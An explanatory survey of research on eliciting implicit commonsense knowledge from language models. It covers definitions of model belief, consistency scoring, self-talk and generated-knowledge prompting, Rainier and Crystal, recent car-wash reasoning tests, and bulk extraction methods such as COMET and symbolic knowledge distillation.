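# Eliciting implicit commonsense knowledge from language models and keeping their stated beliefs consistent

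## What it means for a language model to hold a commonsense belief

Commonsense knowledge is the everyday facts and expectations that people rely on but rarely state, such as that birds have no gills or that a dropped glass may break. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a great deal of it when they answer questions, but their answers are not always consistent. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) includes a real transcript in which a model answered four questions about oxygen. When asked whether oxygen is colourless, the model answered yes, but when asked what colour oxygen is, it answered blue. It then said that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. The answer "blue" can be explained by the blue tint of liquid oxygen, while "green" presumably came from the mention of plants.

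The transcript does not identify the model. The same paper's experiments used Macaw, a question-answering model that is very small by 2026 standards, and a current system would be unlikely to make such a mistake about oxygen. But the puzzle extends beyond this example. If a model gives three answers about one gas, it is unclear which of them, if any, is the model's belief.

### Language models and what people leave unsaid

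*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A chatbot wraps two loops around that function. The inner loop samples one token after another until it has a reply, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Whatever the model has picked up from its training text is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and not as a list of facts. The simplest way to find out what the model holds about oxygen, for example, is to ask it.

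Text is an odd place to learn common sense from, because writers leave most of it out. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. From a large body of text, their program extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue, but don't bother to say that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow.

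Text can imply facts that it doesn't state. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and a model that has read enough such sentences might infer this. Whether models do so seems to depend on their size. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of the bias. Colour is one of the simpler kinds of common sense, so the result covers only a small part of the problem.

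Before models could absorb common sense from text, researchers tried to write it down. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the "advice taker", a program that would reason over sentences in formal logic and that people could improve just by telling it things. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. The oxygen model would fail this test because it had the facts but missed the consequence. McCarthy (1989), in *What is Common Sense?*, described common sense as the key problem for AI. The Cyc project continued the logical approach and has spent decades writing everyday knowledge as axioms. Open Mind Common Sense instead asked volunteers on the internet for everyday knowledge in plain sentences, which became ConceptNet, a graph of three-part assertions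 such as (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with 36 core relations and over 21 million assertions. That total overstates how much common sense the graph records, since 18.1 million of the assertions came from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Much of the everyday material came from the volunteers and from online games that collected facts from players. Hand-built collections still have a role. Kassner and colleagues took many of the rules for BeliefBank from ConceptNet, turning (dog, HasA, tail) into "if X is a dog, X has a tail".

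Every fact in a collection like ConceptNet is explicit, meaning that someone can look it up, but a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit. Philosophers usually call a belief explicit if a person has stored it, and implicit if the person hasn't stored it but could derive it at once from what they have stored. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person who has stored the fact that there are eight planets also implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. It is seldom possible to tell what a language model has stored and what it derives on the spot, so a more practical definition is based on the model's output. In this sense, knowledge is implicit when it affects a model's answers without appearing in them, and it becomes explicit when the model writes it out. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to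 do so.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates standing attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its weights, from those active at a given moment, which it would encode in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a text. This differs from the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, because a fact that is active in the network is still implicit if the model doesn't state it in its output.

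### A thin sense of belief and a richer one

Research on eliciting common sense needs a test for whether a model holds a given statement to be true. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple working definition, under which a model believes X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?". This test takes one query per statement and works on any model that can answer questions. The model's confidence in its answer can serve as the strength of the belief, so a complete record contains the statement, the model's true-or-false judgment and its confidence, for instance ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9).

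Some researchers use the word "belief" rather than "knowledge" because a model's opinions may be wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the common view that knowledge is belief that is true and especially well supported. It notes that the easiest argument that models have beliefs relies on this link: models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. It then points out a gap in the argument, which is that a system can represent a state of affairs without believing it. Belief differs from other representations because it is correct only if it is true. For example, a model that says oxygen is green makes a mistake if it is answering a sincere question, but not if it is writing a fairy tale.

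Researchers who say that a language model believes something use the word in a limited sense, and they know it. In the BeliefBank paper, Kassner and colleagues wrote that a system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?" It should also get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs, as far as its other knowledge and reasoning allow. Philosophers who define belief by dispositions ask for more. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone who believes p tends to assent to p, to show surprise if p turns out false, to accept q on being shown that p implies q, and to rely on p when making plans. A yes-or-no question tests only assent. The oxygen model assents to "oxygen is colourless" but fails the fuller test on the next question.

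Other papers use intermediate standards. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text with the same meaning, when asked directly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead propose that a representation inside the network counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

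*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on how much is lost by settling for the thin sense of belief. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity and each answer as a noisy reading of it. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers on a case to infer its degree of belief, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. The predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

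These cases involved uncertain outcomes, not facts like the colour of oxygen, so applying them to commonsense beliefs requires caution. They suggest that a single answer, even from a strong model, should not be mistaken for the belief itself, although a strong model's directly stated probability turned out to be a fairly good measure of it. For the models of 2020 to 2023, on which most of the founding systems ran, it is safest to use "belief" to mean only the answer a model gave, without assuming that anything stable lay behind it.

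Whether any of this is belief in the full sense is still disputed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Shanahan thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare next-token function, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, but that the word becomes more apt as systems gain the ability to see, look things up and act. Chalmers would avoid the dispute by using broader categories that do not require a mind, and in a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses the term "quasi-beliefs". The working sense of belief does not depend on settling the dispute, because anyone can check whether a model answers yes to a statement.

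### Accuracy and consistency

A set of beliefs is inaccurate if some of them are false, and inconsistent if they cannot all be true together, given the rules that connect them. Beliefs can be consistent but still inaccurate, as an example from the 2023 paper by Kassner and colleagues shows. Their model held the false beliefs that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together these imply that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water, but the model correctly answered "no" to that statement. A program for removing conflicts then changed the "no" to a "yes", which made the three beliefs consistent but left all of them false.

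So consistency does not guarantee truth. Checking for it is useful because a conflict reveals an error even to people who don't know the right answer. Someone who has never studied chemistry can see that the oxygen transcript contains a mistake. However, this inference is only as reliable as the rules used to detect the conflict. "If X is a bird, X can fly" is a useful rule, but a model that breaks it by saying penguins are birds that can't fly is correct.

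The usual measure of consistency comes from Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. It needs a set of beliefs and a set of constraints, which are if-then rules about which statements should be true or false together. The quantity τ (the Greek letter tau) is the share of applicable rules that the beliefs violate:

τ = (rules whose condition the model believes and whose conclusion it does not) ÷ (rules whose condition the model believes)

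The consistency score is 1 − τ. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for "a dolphin is a mammal", "a dolphin is a fish" and "a dolphin breathes air", and "no" for "a dolphin has gills" and "a dolphin is a bird". Checking these answers against four rules gives the following results.

| Rule | Does the model believe the condition? | Does it believe the conclusion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X is a mammal, X breathes air | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
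| If X is a mammal, X is not a fish | Yes | No | Violated |
| If X is a fish, X has gills | Yes | No | Violated |
| If X is a bird, X has feathers | No | – | Does not apply |

Three rules apply and the model violates two of them, so τ is 2/3 and the consistency score is 1/3, or about 33 per cent. Changing the answer to "a dolphin is a fish" from yes to no raises the score to 100 per cent, because both mammal rules then hold and the gills rule no longer applies. The score would also be 100 per cent if the model instead answered that a dolphin is a fish, is not a mammal and has gills. Only the gills rule would then apply, and it would hold, but three of the five answers would be wrong instead of one.

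The bird rule isn't counted because an if-then statement with a false condition is trivially true, and counting such rules as successes would inflate the score. If a hundred rules about what follows if a dolphin is a tree were added, the original answers would satisfy 102 of 104 rules. Li and colleagues also define a global measure, the share of examples in which any rule fails, and observe that a model could improve on it simply by giving answers that don't meet the rules' conditions.

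The score depends on the choice of rules, so figures from different rule sets are not directly comparable. It also ignores how strong a rule is. In BeliefBank's examples, the rule that birds are not fish has a weight of 1.0 and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8, but a violation of either counts equally. Macaw's unaided answers in 2021 scored 72.5 per cent on the BeliefBank rules, so it broke more than one in four of the applicable rules.

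### From a single answer to a corrected set of beliefs

Systems that try to do better than this perform some or all of five operations, which the oxygen transcript can illustrate. The model first states what it is relying on, such as "oxygen is colourless" and "plants produce oxygen". The system then checks each sentence by self-querying, which means asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a model can write a sentence and still answer "no" when asked about it. Next, the system links the sentences with rules. For example, if plants produce oxygen and oxygen is colourless, then the gas that plants produce is colourless. Where the answers break a rule, the system repairs them by changing the labels that carry the smallest total penalty. In the oxygen example, that should mean giving up blue and green. A repair can settle on the wrong answer, as it did with the river deltas, so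 a person may have to correct the result. The system then has to store that correction outside the model and work out which other beliefs depended on the old answer.

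## Prompting a model to state the common sense behind an answer

Asking a model to state the common sense behind an answer makes sense only if unstated common sense affects its answers. Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020), in *Leap-Of-Thought*, gave some of the clearest early evidence that it can. They fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to judge whether a sentence is true. One sentence was "A whale has a belly button", which the model read along with a few other statements, including that mammals have belly buttons and that fish do not. The text didn't say that a whale is a mammal and not a fish, so the model could reason its way to the answer only by supplying that fact itself.

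The model was right 65.2 per cent of the time when given the sentence alone, where guessing would give 50. Its accuracy rose to 88.8 per cent with the extra statements, and to 99.7 per cent when the text also included the facts about categories.

Talmor and colleagues then tested whether the model believed the missing facts by having it judge sentences such as "A whale is a mammal" on their own, which is the working test for belief from the previous section. Where the model had all the needed category beliefs right, it judged the main sentence correctly 99.7 per cent of the time (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent where it had some of them wrong, and to 13.0 per cent where it had all of them wrong. A model that ignored its category beliefs would not do so much worse than chance, so this one was reasoning properly from false beliefs. When the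 researchers added the correct category facts to the text wherever the model had them wrong (17 per cent of the beliefs), overall accuracy rose from 88.8 to 98.3 per cent.

The model might already have learned something about whales and belly buttons, so the researchers repeated the test with made-up properties, such as belonging to "group-1". The pattern held, with accuracy of 95.0 per cent when the model's beliefs were right, 66.3 per cent when they were mixed and 7.1 per cent when they were wrong. The main limit on the result is that the model was trained on about 31,000 examples, half of which required it to fill in a missing category. But a second version, trained on two other datasets that never required it to combine stated and unstated knowledge, still improved from 65.4 to 79.1 per cent when given the extra statements.

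### Self-talk

In these experiments, the model did not write out its common sense. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, tried to get models to generate it as text, then gave them that text as input. They used GPT-2 and similar models, without further training, on six multiple-choice tests. One question, from WinoGrande, requires choosing which of two people, Brett and Ian, took longer to find a job after graduating, and the passage mentions an internship. The method has three steps.

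1. The model asks questions. The researchers wrote a stock of question openings for each test, such as "What is the purpose of". The model reads the passage and an opening and completes the question, here with "the internship?". It does this five times for each opening.
2. The model answers its own questions. Each question opening has a matching answer opening, in this case "The purpose of the internship is", and the model completes it ten times. One result was that the purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs. Shwartz and colleagues call such a sentence a clarification. The question has then done its work, and the system discards it.
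3. A language model, either the same one or another, scores the possible answers. It reads the passage with "Brett" or "Ian" filled in and one clarification added, and computes how predictable the whole text is.

The score is the average surprise per token, −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it. The method takes each possible answer's lowest score across all the clarifications, then picks the answer with the lowest score overall.

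Self-talk raised accuracy from 53.0 to 66.0 per cent on COPA (a small test of cause and effect), from 63.4 to 69.5 on PIQA (physical tasks), from 50.6 to 58.0 on MC-TACO (the timing of events) and from 41.1 to 43.9 on Social IQa (social situations). It made almost no difference on WinoGrande (54.8 to 55.1), where guessing gives about 50 per cent, and accuracy fell from 34.0 to 26.9 on CommonsenseQA, a test of general knowledge. These figures compare the best set-up with clarifications to the best set-up without them, and the two sometimes used models of different sizes. Averaged over all the scoring models, the gains were smaller, at about 4 points on PIQA and 2 to 3 on MC-TACO.

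### Generated knowledge prompting

The fixed question openings limited what self-talk could bring out, and someone had to write new ones for each test. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced the openings with examples. They gave GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, a short instruction and five demonstrations, each pairing a question with a helpful human-written statement.

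The statement in each demonstration should turn the question into explicit reasoning without giving the answer away. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. "Penguins have two wings" would be a bad demonstration, because the model would learn to write answers instead of reasons.

An example from NumerSense shows how the rest works. In this test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with "no" or a number from zero to ten, and here the sentence is "clams have evolved to have [gap] shells". T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that had no training on this test, gave "no" a probability of 0.37 and the correct answer, "two", only 0.18, so without help it would have answered that clams have no shells.

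GPT-3 then read the instruction, the five demonstrations and the clam question. It wrote 20 statements, and the system threw out blanks and duplicates. One of those that remained was "Clams have a bivalve shell". The system put each statement in front of the question in turn, so T5 faced the question up to 21 times, once bare and once with each statement. With the bivalve statement in front, T5 gave "two" a probability of 0.89. The system picks the answer with the highest probability found anywhere in these runs:

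chosen answer = the a that maximises max over m of p(a | qₘ)

Here a is a possible answer, q₀ is the question alone and qₘ is the question with statement m in front of it. Since 0.89 was the highest value, the answer became "two", and the bivalve statement is the selected one. That statement doesn't mention the number two, so T5 still had to supply the link from "bivalve" to two shells, and some of the common sense remained implicit after elicitation.

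The gains were largest for models that had no training on the test in question.

| Test | Model that answers | Accuracy without statements (%) | Accuracy with statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | T5, not fine-tuned | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| QASC (school science) | T5, not fine-tuned | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| QASC | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | Unicorn, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 73.0 |
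| CommonsenseQA | T5, not fine-tuned | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.3 |

The CommonsenseQA figures come from the development set (questions set aside for tuning a method) and the rest from test sets. On the NumerSense development set, statements from the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 raised T5's score by 10.5 points, and those from the 6.7-billion version raised it by 5.0. Statements from smaller versions made no significant difference. Accuracy improved with more statements up to about 20, then began to fall.

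GPT-3's accuracy on NumerSense also rose by 9.0 points when it was given its own statements before answering. So at least in 2021, a model that could state a relevant fact might still fail to apply it when asked a question directly.

### Training a model to write useful statements

GPT-3 wrote whatever seemed to fit the demonstrations, and nothing told it whether a statement had helped. The same research group supplied that feedback in Rainier, a small model of 0.77 billion parameters whose only job is to write statements for another model. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *Rainier*, first trained it to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The reward came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that stayed frozen throughout:

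r = ½ [tanh(margin with the statement) − tanh(margin without it)]

The margin is UnifiedQA's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer, so it is positive when UnifiedQA would answer correctly. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If a statement moves the margin from −2 to 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one, the reward is about 0.96. If it moves the margin from 2 to 3, making UnifiedQA more confident in a right answer, the reward is only about 0.02. A statement that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets a negative reward. A further penalty keeps Rainier from moving too far from the fluent sentences it learned to imitate, but no part of the reward measures whether the statement is true.

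Rainier's statements raised UnifiedQA's average accuracy from 55.07 to 60.36 per cent on five tests whose training questions had been used to train Rainier. GPT-3's statements raised it to 59.54, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger than Rainier. Training Rainier by imitation alone gave 57.00. On four tests that weren't used in Rainier's training, its statements raised accuracy less, from 39.59 to 41.53, and GPT-3's statements were clearly better, at 45.00. Rainier's statements also helped question-answering models that weren't used in its training, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned phrases that happen to change UnifiedQA's answers.

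*Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to write a statement about a question and then answer the question using that statement. The researchers trained T5 models of three sizes to do this. When asked what comes from cows, Crystal wrote "Cows produce milk" and chose the correct answer, "nutritious fluid", from eight options, while a T5 model trained to answer directly chose pork. The reward has the same form as Rainier's, but the margins come from Crystal itself. The researchers never trained Crystal to answer without a statement, so that it would not learn to bypass what it had written.

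Crystal scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on the 10 datasets it trained on than T5 models trained to answer the same questions directly, and 2.0 to 4.3 points higher on 15 new datasets. The largest Crystal model scored 84.6 per cent on the first group, compared with 82.5 for the corresponding T5 model, and 80.4 per cent on the second, compared with 76.8. Reinforcement learning added only about half a point on the training datasets. Most of the gain came from the earlier stage, in which the model learned to write statements like GPT-3's and to use them to answer questions.

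### Useful statements and true ones

A gain in accuracy shows that the added text changed some answers, but not that the text states knowledge the model was already using. In most of the experiments with generated knowledge prompting, GPT-3 wrote the statements and a different model answered, so the statements could at best reveal what GPT-3 knew. And when a statement corrects a wrong answer, the answering model can't have been using that fact properly beforehand.

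The generated text may raise scores without serving as knowledge. Shwartz and colleagues replaced the self-talk clarifications with fragments of up to five words from Google's counts of common word sequences. On PIQA, these fragments added 4.4 points on average, slightly more than the clarifications from any language model. They suggest that an unhelpful clarification can still raise a score by containing words associated with the right answer.

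Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on generated knowledge prompting, and the results varied. On the QASC development set, T5 scored 48.2 per cent with nothing added, 55.8 with GPT-3's continuations of the question text, and 58.3 with statements elicited from GPT-3. Three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on asking for facts, though facts may still have helped, since a continuation can contain relevant ones. With the fine-tuned UnifiedQA on CommonsenseQA, random sentences did as well as elicited statements (85.4 against 85.3 per cent). The best support for the method comes from NumerSense, where continuations added 3 points and elicited statements added 10.5.

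Choosing the most confident answer does not filter out false statements, because a false statement that points firmly to one option will beat a true one that leaves the question open. In one example from *Generated Knowledge Prompting*, T5 had to complete "an easel can have [gap] or four legs" and was split between two and three. The method selected the statement "A tripod is a kind of easel", and T5 then correctly answered "three". But the statement reverses the relationship, since many easels are tripods and most tripods are not easels.

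All four projects asked people to judge the statements, though not in the same way.

| System | Which statements people judged | Judged true | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-talk (2020) | Those that turned a wrong answer into a right one | About 60% | About 40% |
| Generated knowledge prompting (2021) | Those that changed an answer for better or worse | 83% | 72% |
| Rainier (2022) | The statement selected for each question | 64% | 58% |
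| Crystal (2023) | Statements for 100 random questions | Not rated | 34% gave real support to the answer |

The self-talk result is the hardest to reconcile with treating elicited text as the model's reasons. People found fewer than half of those clarifications helpful, although every one had corrected an answer. By 2021, people's judgments matched the effect on answers much more closely. Among the statements that corrected an answer, people judged 93 per cent helpful for generated knowledge prompting and 84 per cent for Rainier. Much of the change is probably because GPT-3 wrote better sentences than GPT-2, but the judges also differed. Self-talk used crowd workers, while the later projects used experts in language processing. Reinforcement learning does not seem to have made the statements more truthful. People judged a quarter of Rainier's statements false and 24 per cent harmful, meaning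 likely to lead someone to a wrong answer.

For Crystal, the experts applied a stricter test, asking whether the statement could form a non-trivial part of a chain of reasoning to the model's answer. In 34 per cent of cases it could. Another 19 per cent of the statements just paraphrased the question together with the answer, and 31 per cent were on topic but supported none of the options. The rest repeated the question, were irrelevant or contradicted the answer. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Crystal was asked what an anemometer measures, correctly wrote that it measures wind speed and direction, and then chose air pressure. The T5 model that answered directly got this question right.

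None of these four systems used self-querying, so nobody knows whether the models would have judged their own statements true. The systems also judged each statement separately, whereas maieutic prompting (2022) looks for a consistent set of explanations. The design of *Leap-Of-Thought* gives better evidence than any of the four that a model uses a belief to answer. Talmor and colleagues measured a belief separately, predicted from it which questions the model would get wrong, and then changed the relevant fact to see whether the answers changed.

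### Models that reason before they answer

Current models often write at length before answering, because the user asks for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) or because their developers trained them to do it, so a separate step for eliciting background knowledge may be redundant. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested this on factual questions, not common sense, with four models that reason by default. Forcing them to skip their reasoning made recall 6.9 per cent worse on average, but telling them to think step by step improved it by only 0.8 per cent, so their default reasoning already provided most of the benefit. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scored knowledge and reasoning separately in 16 models and found that chain-of-thought prompts significantly raised the reasoning scores but not the knowledge scores.

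Most of the recent evidence on common sense comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models said to walk, overlooking that the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), an early experiment, reports that one model went from 0 to 85 per cent correct when a structured prompt called STAR made it name its goal before working out how to reach it. A follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same prompt produced the right answer in all 100 trials when used alone. But when it was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it worked in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

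The trouble with such tests is that a model can say "drive" without thinking about the car, simply because driving seems the safer answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore paired each question with a near-identical one in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. Their score, called selectivity, is

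S = P(the cautious answer when the requirement applies) − P(the same answer when it doesn't)

A model that always says "drive" gets a selectivity score of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The researchers tested ten models on 100 such pairs, which human raters had checked. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer almost every time the requirement applied, but it also gave the cautious answer 18 per cent of the time when the requirement was absent, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and the human raters 0.87, though the human score is inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which questions to keep.

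Li and colleagues then tried the modern equivalent of generated knowledge prompting by telling four models to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed. This changed selectivity by between −0.04 and +0.03, and no change was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. Simply telling the models to think step by step had no measurable effect either. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, the only reliable change among the twelve combinations of prompt and model. On an earlier, unpaired set of 500 questions, listing conditions had seemed to help GPT-5.4 a good deal, raising the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. On the pairs, it mainly made GPT-5.4 more cautious where caution wasn't needed. The format may have limited the benefit somewhat, because the standard instructions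 asked for the chosen option on the first line of the reply.

Stating the requirement in the question helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "a couch is too heavy to carry" raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 11 for Qwen3-32B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. The irrelevant clauses had almost no effect, which is more reassuring than the 2021 result with random sentences. But people supplied the facts here, and it is harder to get a model to come up with the right fact and give it the right weight.

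The weight that models give the implicit fact seems to be a large part of the problem. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each of seven open-weight models preferred walking. The need to bring the car should have ruled walking out, but it only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount at every distance. So the implicit fact did affect the answer, as it did in *Leap-Of-Thought*, but a short enough distance could outweigh it.

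Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, are more optimistic about elicitation. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers to distract from the problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined the request 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight models did so less than 30 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the questions that models tended to fail, so these figures do not represent everyday performance. When they removed the distracting task and asked four of the models about the underlying fact, the models got more than 90 per cent of the retested cases right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it.

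The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. They retested only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and complied anyway, so the result is weak evidence about cases in which it never mentioned the problem. Prompts telling a model to check first whether the task is feasible raised scores substantially, but the set contains only trick questions, so a model that objected to everything would score perfectly. The results from paired questions give good reason to suspect that part of the gain is just extra caution.

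Both lines of work also give indirect evidence on whether a model's written reasoning states the common sense it relies on. They show that a model can state a fact without using it. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 44.0 per cent of GLM-5.1's responses stated that the request was impossible and then carried on with it, compared with 13.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A prompt that forced an explicit verdict on feasibility helped less than a looser instruction to check. The researchers suspect that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a similar gap in reasoning models given unsolvable maths problems. Prompts that hinted at the answer mostly changed what the models said about whether a problem could be solved, and had less effect on the internal signal that tracked whether it could.

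In one condition of the car-wash follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials. A search for set phrases found that 7 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those recommended driving. The other 4 correct responses did not mention it.

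## Extracting a model's knowledge in bulk

Self-talk and generated knowledge prompting produce a few statements to help with one question. Other methods extract thousands or millions of statements from a model without a particular question to answer. People can search, count and check the resulting collection, as they can with ConceptNet.

### Filling in blanks

The simplest method is to take facts that people have already collected and leave out a word. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test called LAMA by turning entries from ConceptNet and several encyclopaedic sources into sentences with a gap. They measured how highly a model ranked the right word among the words in a fixed list. *BERTnesia* (2020) gives the example "Rocks are [gap]", where the expected word is "solid".

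BERT-large, a model from 2018, correctly filled 19.2 per cent of the gaps in the ConceptNet sentences and 32.3 per cent of those in the largest encyclopaedic set, according to *Entities as Experts* (2020). The commonsense score probably understates what the model had learned. The test accepts only one answer for each gap, even when several are true, as with "Rocks are hard" and "Rocks are heavy". The answer must also be a single token, whereas everyday knowledge often needs a phrase. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added "not" to the same sentences, which tests consistency more than the amount a model knows.

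A more basic limit is that the test can only find facts that somebody thought to include. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, after the psychologists' term for judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. They found that GPT-4o-mini could state a good deal about hobbies and art periods, which a test built from existing collections of facts would have missed because those collections do not cover these topics.

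### Training a model to write common sense

In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to write new entries for a collection of commonsense knowledge. Each entry is a triple, such as (take a nap, Causes, have energy), and the model takes the first two parts and generates the third. The researchers started from OpenAI's first GPT model and trained one version on ConceptNet and another on ATOMIC, a collection of 877,000 human-written triples about everyday events, including what a person must do before going to the store.

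Human judges accepted 91.7 per cent of COMET's ConceptNet triples and 77.5 per cent of its ATOMIC triples. The ATOMIC rate was not far below the 86.2 per cent for ATOMIC's own human-written triples, but that was for one completion per prompt. It fell to 63.3 per cent with two completions and 56.5 per cent with ten, which is a problem for anyone who wants statements in bulk.

It is also unclear how much of this knowledge came from the language model. Bosselut and colleagues trained a copy on only the ATOMIC triples, with no pretraining on general text, and judges still accepted 49.5 per cent of its output at ten completions per prompt. Pretraining therefore added 7 points, and the human-written triples alone could account for the rest.

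### Distilling common sense from GPT-3

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula et al., 2021) relied much less on human-written triples. "Distillation" usually means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Here the student learns from sentences the teacher has written, which people can read and check. The method has four steps.

1. GPT-3 writes events. Each prompt shows it ten events, drawn at random from 100 human-written ones such as "X looks at flowers", and it adds another. This produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in the latest human-written version of ATOMIC.
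2. A smaller, cheaper version of GPT-3 writes inferences. For each event it writes ten completions for each of seven relations, including what X needed beforehand, how X feels afterwards and what might get in the way. One result was that if X starts running, X gets in shape. Another was that X can't sing a song if X can't remember the lyrics. After the researchers removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million triples remained.
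3. A critic filters the triples. People judged 10,000 of them, and the researchers used these judgments to train and test a RoBERTa model that predicts whether a person would accept a triple.
4. A student, GPT-2 XL, learns to complete triples from those that the critic lets through.

The student in effect learns from a teacher that writes triple x with probability proportional to P(x) × A(x), where P(x) is the probability that GPT-3 writes x, and A(x) is 1 when the critic accepts x and 0 when it doesn't. The researchers can make the critic stricter by raising the confidence it needs to accept a triple.

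| Collection | Triples (millions) | Accepted by people (%) | Accuracy of a student trained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written ATOMIC, same seven relations | 0.6 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3, no critic | 6.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-3, mildest critic | 5.1 | 88.4 | – |
| GPT-3, stricter | 4.4 | 91.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT-3, stricter still | 3.0 | 95.3 | – |
| GPT-3, strictest critic | 2.5 | 96.4 | 87.5 |

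Removing the worst fifth of GPT-3's triples made the rest better than the human-written collection. West and colleagues estimate that generating their collection cost about $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for the human-written one. Among the student models trained on GPT-3's triples, the one trained on the fewest did best, so the quality of the triples mattered more than their number.

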